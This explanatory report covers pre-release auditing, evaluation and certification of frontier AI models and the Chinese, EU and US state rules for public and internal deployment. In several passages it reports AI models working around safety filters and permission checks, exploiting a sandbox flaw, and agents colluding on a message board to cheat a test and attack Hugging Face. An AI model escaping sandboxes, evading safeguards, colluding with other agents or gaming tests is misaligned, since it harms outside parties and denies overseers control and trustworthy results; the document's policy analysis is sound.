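# Auditing and Certifying AI Models Before Public Release

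## What a pre-release audit is and who carries it out

A pre-release audit of an AI model is an independent check of the model, and of what its developer claims about it, before people outside the company can use it. The auditor uses material the public never sees, such as test logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model that can repair a company's software can often also break into it, and the developer has to test the model to find out how well it does either. Makers of drugs and aircraft have faced outside checks for decades, but AI developers still run most of the tests themselves and usually decide whether the results are good enough.

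### From training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical process for building a language model. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards.) Anthropic gathered public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated, then removed duplicates and filtered the rest. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns from this material to predict text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others.

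During training, Anthropic saves snapshots of the model and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, the measures that keep a model from causing harm. Staff then try the model on their own work. Anthropic monitors this use and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Outside testers also try the model, and one saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

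At the end of the audit, managers decide whether to release the model and in what form. Anthropic released the same weights as two models, Fable 5.1 for the general public and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Managers can also decide against a general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its capabilities had increased sharply, so Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

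An auditor could step in at any of these points, but each has a drawback. If the auditor examines the training data before training starts, the developer can still easily remove anything harmful, but there is no model to test. Checking an early snapshot leaves time for repairs, but the public will get a different version. The final snapshot is the version the public will get, but by then the launch date is close. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that commercial pressure can lead safety teams to narrow a review or sign off too early. Auditors have little time in any case. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's programming interface.

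Evaluators can check a model without waiting for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed four-week window. Models also need checking after launch, because companies keep changing them and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

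### Evaluation, audit, certificate and licence

People use these four words loosely, and a reader who confuses them may think a model has been examined more thoroughly than it has.

An evaluation tests a model, for example by giving it fifty hacking tasks and reporting how many it completes. The result may be very informative, but it doesn't show whether the developer followed its own safety policy. METR (2026) stated explicitly that its pre-release work on Claude Opus 5.5 gathered evidence on how far the model could speed up AI research, and did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

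An audit starts from a developer's claims. Suppose the developer says it ran the fifty tasks on the version it is about to sell, gave the model good tools, and now has filters that block the attacks the model managed to carry out. The auditor asks for the logs, compares the tested file with the one going on sale, and talks to the people who ran the tests. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit therefore normally includes evaluations, but it must also verify the developer's claims.

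By that definition, there was no frontier AI auditing in December 2025. However, Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. In a later review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, a weakness in the argument that a capability score would not have exposed.

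When an auditor relies on confidential material, outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they would if it were reporting results on a public benchmark.

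A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a model or an organisation meets a stated standard. It requires a written standard and a body that others accept as competent to apply it. Formal recognition of that competence is called accreditation. A system card is not a certificate, because the developer writes it about its own product. Voluntary certificates can still matter. Citing the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, Brundage and colleagues argue that companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid products that lack it. For frontier AI, they recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, which suggests that much of this certification system was still missing in January 2026.

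A licence is a permission without which release is unlawful. Medicines are a familiar example, though the United States made approval before sale mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed more than 100 people. The line between a certificate and a licence can blur, because a legislature may make a certificate compulsory, as the US Congress did for parts of aviation in 1926. In practice, a document functions as a licence if a company that goes ahead without it breaks the law, rather than just losing some customers.

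### The three kinds of assessor

Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, all tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the model's system card, which covers all three sets of tests.

The developer tests the model first and does more of the testing than anyone else. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and used the findings of outside testers as one input to its launch decision. No outsider can match a developer's access to the model or its knowledge of how training went. But the company that judges whether a launch is safe also profits from it. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's process mostly leads to good decisions, but he rejects its finding that the successor model, Mythos 5.2, stays below one of its thresholds for autonomous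 AI research. He also complains that Anthropic, which sets its own thresholds, does not make clear what score would have crossed the higher one for biological risk.

Private evaluators are companies and non-profits that test other people's models. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using API access and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These observations, published on 9 November, date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's terms were stricter in June, when its legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. These terms don't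 show that the findings were wrong, but they do mean that "independent" evaluators are more independent in ownership than in how they work.

Government institutes are the third kind. Britain has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Some knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks is secret, so only certain governments can test for it properly. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety issues before release that developers then fixed. But they argue against leaving audits mainly to governments, which struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the pace of the industry. They propose that private auditors do the work while public bodies set the rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligence.

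Government testers are free of the developer's commercial interest, but there is also a political reason for caution, because they depend on politicians for their access and instructions. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and dropped the request in October 2026. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the American centre, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

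### From voluntary commitments to deadlines

Pre-release checks began as promises, with no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that both insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. Later that year Britain founded the institute that became AISI, and the United States followed with the forerunner of CAISI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Some developers doubted early on that such promises would be enough. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) described the company's own safety policy as insufficient because it relied on a single private company's decisions about itself. Anthropic proposed a quick automated test for every large system, with a deeper examination by experts if that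 test raised a concern, and expected that the law would eventually require some third-party testing before wide deployment.

By 2026 part of that expectation had come true. The EU and California have binding rules for frontier developers, and China has its own for services that companies offer to the public. US federal policy has relied on voluntary measures. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government had not published it. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,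 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the auditor has found anything.

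### Model A and the order of the work

An invented case helps show how the rules and methods fit together. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains Model A with 2 × 10^26 FLOP (two hundred trillion trillion arithmetic operations). Its staff use the model for two months before the company offers it to the public in the United States, the EU and China.

Each of these facts can change the company's obligations and to whom it owes them. Lawmakers often use training compute, and sometimes revenue, to decide which developers a rule covers. The two months of internal use raise the question of whether the model should be checked before launch or before any employee uses it. Because the company is entering three markets, the same model may have to meet three sets of requirements.

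The work on Model A has a natural order because an early mistake undermines the later steps. A capability score is of little use if auditors don't know which version of the model was tested, and they can't judge whether the safeguards are strong enough without knowing what those safeguards need to prevent.

1. Scope: establish whether any law or commitment requires a check of Model A, and from what date.
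2. Auditor: choose who will examine it, and agree on what they may see and publish.
3. Identity: confirm that the model under test is the one the public will get, and trace the components that went into it.
4. Data: find out where the training material came from.
5. Capabilities: measure the most dangerous things Model A can do when a skilled tester tries to bring them out.
6. Repeatability: see whether a second run, or a second team, gets the same result.
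7. Safeguards: attack the refusals and filters, and look for signs that the model behaves differently outside a test.
8. Pass mark: compare the results with a standard, preferably one that somebody fixed before the results came in.
9. Decision: release Model A, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. Who has the power to choose depends on the country and, in many cases, is still the company alone.

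## Deciding whether a model must be checked before public release

Before anyone tests Model A, its developer has to find out whether the law requires a check, which depends on where the company wants to release the model. China regulates services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model behind them. The EU and three US states mainly look at how much computation went into training, and the states also look at the developer's revenue.

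Only China makes the developer wait for a regulator's approval. In the EU, the developer must assess the model and will normally send the regulator a report, but it can launch without waiting for a reply. California, New York and Illinois require documents. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but that audit examines the company's compliance and doesn't have to happen before any particular release.

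### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but exempt companies that only use a model internally.

Article 17 contains the main duty before launch. If a service could shape public opinion, as general-purpose chatbots can, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator. In practice, the provider sends its local cyberspace office a safety assessment, an account of the training data and the results of its own tests. The local office reviews these documents and tries out the service, and the national regulator makes the final decision. The filing works much like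 a licence, because regulators can refuse it and expect a provider to have it accepted before opening the service to the public, although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, only means putting something on record.

Officials mostly care about what the service will tell its users. The Measures ban content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system, as well as terrorism, discrimination and false information, and require training data to come from lawful sources. A completed filing is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could help someone break into a computer network.

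The procedure is simpler for a company that builds its service on an already filed model, for example by calling it through a programming interface. The company registers with the local office and shows its users the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and another 105 registered ones, and both totals have grown since.

A provider that skips these steps risks a warning, an order to fix the problem or the suspension of its service. The authorities can also act against foreign services, so the maker of Model A can't avoid the rules by running the model from servers abroad.

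### The EU's model report and outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models have "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

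A developer in this group must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that the Act leaves these duties broad and lets the developer do the evaluation itself. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

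Suppose the maker of Model A has signed. Before release, it must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares these estimates with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only once every risk is acceptable. The company chooses the limits itself, but setting them early makes it harder to relax them when a launch date is close.

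The company explains all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report includes anything external evaluators have written. The public may see very little of it, because the company has to publish a summary only in some cases, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The company has to show that the two perform comparably on benchmarks and are alike in other respects, such as architecture. Usually only the company that built both models has that information, unless the older one is open-weight. The exception seems reasonable for a minor update but riskier for a new model whose dangerous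 abilities the benchmarks miss. The second exception applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator, and it could matter a good deal while such evaluators are scarce.

According to CSIS, industry objected that even this reduced requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

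The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Model A's developer, with a turnover of $2 billion, could be fined up to about $60 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission does not have to approve a model before release, so a dangerous model could already be on the market when the Commission steps in.

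The AI Act requires something closer to certification before sale for a different kind of product, the "high-risk" AI system, which has a sensitive use such as screening job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers assess many of these systems themselves, but some need an outside body. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, most of which the Act had scheduled for August 2026. These rules have little bearing on the release of Model A as a general-purpose model. If a customer turns Model A into a recruitment tool, the assessment covers the tool.

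### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives its start date as 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as far narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

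California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation.

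Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. A small developer needs to give only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses, any restrictions and contact details. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by reporting that none were. A system card containing this information is enough. Giving a model to a testing organisation such as METR doesn't count as release, so a developer can arrange outside tests before publishing anything.

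SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can therefore comply without assessing many of the harms that the EU's rules cover, such as large-scale manipulation.

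A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, which describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides on release. California leaves these choices to the company, including the criteria for when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. But the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of annual revenue for Model A's maker. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers.

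Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends this design as a way to produce evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design and disclose their own risk management, and government bodies then check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Government checking looks underdeveloped in California so far. SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to test models before release, and an official who reads a transparency report will mostly be reading the company's own summary.

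New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and requires nearly the same report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

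In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. This condition resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, not whether the model is safe. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

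Neither California nor New York requires an outside check of the model or the company, though legislators in both states tried to include one. According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE had such a requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was removed before signing. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. A later bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) would require large developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. From 2029, the verifier would have to be accredited by the state. The bill went to committee on 29 July 2026.

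Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing a disclosure statement much like New York's. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The auditor must be independent and technically competent, and must report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

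The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state's Senate passed, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids the company to make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, though the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies.

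The annual audit is a real improvement on a company's own summary, but no release has to wait for it. A developer could launch three models in 2028 and learn only afterwards that its risk assessment for the first one was inadequate. The auditor also checks whether the company followed its own framework, not how dangerous the model is, so a company with a weak framework could still get a clean report.

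Congress may replace all three laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block a release.

### Applying the rules to Model A

Suppose the company launches Model A in all three markets in February 2027. Model A and its developer are above every threshold. Suppose the company also trains a smaller variant from scratch, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and launches it the same day.

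| Jurisdiction | Model A (2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Variant (3 × 10^25 FLOP) | Must a regulator approve the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing | The same | Yes, in practice |
| EU, if the company has signed the Code | Risk assessment, model report, and external evaluation unless an exception applies | The same | No |
| California | Published framework, and a transparency report with risk summaries | Nothing under SB 53 | No |
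| New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Nothing under RAISE | No |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement now; published framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Nothing under SB 315 | No |

The three state laws no longer cover the variant, while its treatment in the EU and China doesn't change. The company might still publish a system card for it in the United States, but these laws wouldn't require one.

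The company's revenue also affects its duties in California and New York. If the company had earned $400 million instead of $2 billion, Model A would still be a frontier model, but the company would have to provide only the short report with basic facts. The EU's systemic-risk duties would stay the same, because they don't depend on revenue.

Whether the variant counts as a frontier model can also depend on how the company makes it. If the company trains Model A a little further, the state laws count the original training run as well, so the result is still a frontier model. The classification is less clear if the company trains a small new model on Model A's outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model may have much of Model A's ability, but the state definitions don't mention the compute used to train Model A in this case.

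### Is training compute the right trigger?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous.

The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to match Model A halves every year. After one year, a competitor could build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. The state laws apply only above that figure, so they would not cover the new model, even though it would be as dangerous as Model A, which they do cover. After a little over four years, an equivalent model would fall below the EU's lower threshold. Developers can also make a finished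 model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer, and neither adds to its training compute.

Legislators have tried to fix this. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap but capable R1 model in January 2025, an earlier version of RAISE included a separate, lower threshold for distilled models that had cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS points out that a rule naming one technique would miss small, powerful models built in other ways, and New York eventually dropped the threshold. A pending bill in Michigan would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. That could include a cheap model from a rich laboratory, but it would miss one from a newcomer.

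It can also be hard for outsiders to check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three came from Anthropic, which had held back Mythos Preview a month earlier because of its hacking ability. Anthropic was probably missing because of incomplete data, since outsiders can only guess at the compute behind many recent models. A regulator that relied on public information could easily overlook a model that the law covers.

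Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to determine who must do the assessment, and that the danger is then measured in the assessment itself. Compute is practical for this purpose because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. If the law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to test for those capabilities just to find out whether the law required the tests. A high threshold also exempts the many small companies and universities whose models are far less advanced than the leading ones.

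This seems right as a defence of using compute as a first filter, but it is a weaker defence of using compute alone, as the state laws do when they define a frontier model. The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold and a developer can contest the presumption for a model above it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, but wrote that more legislation might then be needed. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell early on that the law covers them, which is easy with a compute threshold, and whether outsiders can verify this, which is hard.

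A yearly recommendation is also slow, because a capable small model could appear at any time. If a state could designate individual models, as the Commission can, it could respond without waiting for the legislature. The state would still need a way to notice such a model. A short capability test, like the one Anthropic proposed in 2024 for every large system, could help if it also covered some models below 10^26 FLOP.

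## What applies when a model is used only inside the company

Employees of Model A's developer will use the model for two months before anyone else can, and most duties that come with a public launch don't apply during that time. China exempts internal use completely, California requires confidential summaries of the risks, and EU law is unclear. This matters because companies can keep their strongest models in-house for months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees disagree about whether to release such models at all.

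### China's exemption

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The exemption does not depend on the model's size or abilities, so Model A's developer could give the model to ten thousand employees without a security assessment or a filing.

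The exemption became explicit only after public comments on an April 2023 draft. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that it gave developers fewer rules to follow while building a model and let ordinary companies use generative AI to work more efficiently without worrying about compliance. According to Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI*, regulators limited the rules to public services because they wanted to support the technology.

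The exemption fits the purpose of the filing, since a chatbot that only employees can use is unlikely to sway public opinion. But it also means the Measures don't cover an internal model that could break into other companies' networks.

### The unsettled position in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model "on the market" in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this means making the model available there for the first time, for example through a programming interface, a download or another product. Internal use also counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights. A company that uses its own small model to summarise meetings would probably not have these duties, but it would if it used the model to decide whom to dismiss.

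The exemption for internal use comes from Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats the absence of systemic risk as a condition of the exemption. Model A's training used twenty times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the model can't meet that condition unless its developer successfully contests the presumption.

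However, lawyers can argue that the duties don't apply to Model A before launch, in which case the company needs no exemption. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The Act's article on scope refers to placing a model on the market, but not to a company using its own model. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

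The opposing argument depends on the difference between a model and a system, which combines a model with other components such as tools and an interface. The Act applies when a company puts a *system* into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Employees nearly always use a model through a system, so on this reading the duties begin with internal use. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

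I find the second reading more sensible as policy, but it has a weak point for a company like Model A's developer.

If all the company's staff work in California, it is hard to argue that the company is using the system in the Union. A lawyer arguing that the law applies would then have to rely on another part of the article on scope, which covers systems whose output is used in the Union.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Model A doesn't qualify, because its developer plans to sell it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Apollo Research reads this exemption as ending with the first deployment, even an internal one.

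A model used only to help design its successor is a harder case, because its maker could claim the exemption for scientific research. The Act seems to distinguish scientific research from product research but defines neither. Pistillo draws an analogy with the EU's rules on chemicals, which make a similar distinction. Under those rules, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process. By that analogy, using a model to speed up work on the next commercial model is probably product research, so the exemption wouldn't apply.

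Under either reading, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must account for the period when it used a model only internally, if it later releases that model. The Code requires the company to assess risks throughout the model's life, including during development, and to describe in its model report how it has used the model. For Model A, the regulator might learn about the two months of internal use only at launch. If the narrower reading is right, the regulator might never receive a report on a model that stays inside the company.

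### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't require a public transparency report for a model used only inside the company, because the company isn't making the model available to a third party. But it does require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

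The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. They are confidential, and only officials who need the information may see them. On a three-month schedule, Model A's developer could finish its two months of internal use and launch the model before the next summary was due.

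The deadline is shorter for a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering it, stating whether it involved internal use. The narrow definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, although the best time to warn the authorities would be when the theft happens.

New York's disclosure requirement will also cover large developers whose models stay inside the company, but the statement contains nothing about safety.

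| Jurisdiction | Model A during two months of internal use | Model A at public launch |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nothing under the Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing |
| EU, if the company has signed the Code | Unclear whether the Act applies yet | Risk assessment that also covers development, model report, and external evaluation unless an exception applies |
| California | Published framework, confidential risk summaries and incident reports | The same, plus a public transparency report |

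### Why lawmakers treat internal use more lightly

A company knows who its employees are, and it can train them, record what they do with the model and dismiss anyone who misuses it. A public service may have millions of users, some of whom will try to get help with a crime. Many safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon, mainly protect against strangers, so they are less necessary when only employees can use the model.

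An internal model is also easier to withdraw than a released one, because the company can switch it off without breaking a contract or disrupting a customer's business. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies others have downloaded.

Rules for internal models would also slow research. Developers save many snapshots during training and try ideas that they soon abandon. If each snapshot needed a filing, engineers would spend much of their time on paperwork for models that nobody will use. Safety work would slow too, because researchers often need to study a model with its safeguards removed.

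Testing a model requires using it, so a rule that banned all use before testing would also ban the tests. For example, a developer can only find out how a model behaves during a week of programming by giving it a week of programming to do.

These are good reasons not to apply the launch rules to every experiment. They are most convincing when the danger comes from the people using the model, and less so when it comes from the model's own behaviour or from someone stealing it. For instance, being able to withdraw a model easily only helps if the company notices the problem in time.

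### How harm can start inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited.

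*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, running in separate sandboxes, had used a shared message board to work together on cheating in the test. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, an attempt to get the answers. OpenAI missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board.

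This attack is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It also weakens the argument from testing, because it happened during a test, the kind of internal use that exemptions are most likely to protect. California's incident rule might not cover a similar case. Nobody was reported hurt, so the developer would have to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

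Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Advanced AI Framework* that a model that is safe to deploy is still not safe if someone can steal it. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. An unreleased model may be a more attractive target than a public one, because it is more capable and rivals have no other way to use it.

The third worry is that companies will use their internal models to build better ones, faster than anyone outside can follow. The EU's Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's data to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models scored about five points higher on average on AECI, a capability index. It is hard to say how much five points matter in practice, but the comparison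 suggests that outsiders who judged Anthropic by its public models would have consistently underestimated its capabilities.

Lighter rules for internal use could also encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. A company can profit from an unreleased model by using it for research or selling what it produces. The incentive is probably modest for now, since developers earn much of their money by selling access to models and California's launch report takes little work to write. It would grow if lawmakers made release much harder without tightening the rules for internal use.

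### What developers check before and during internal use

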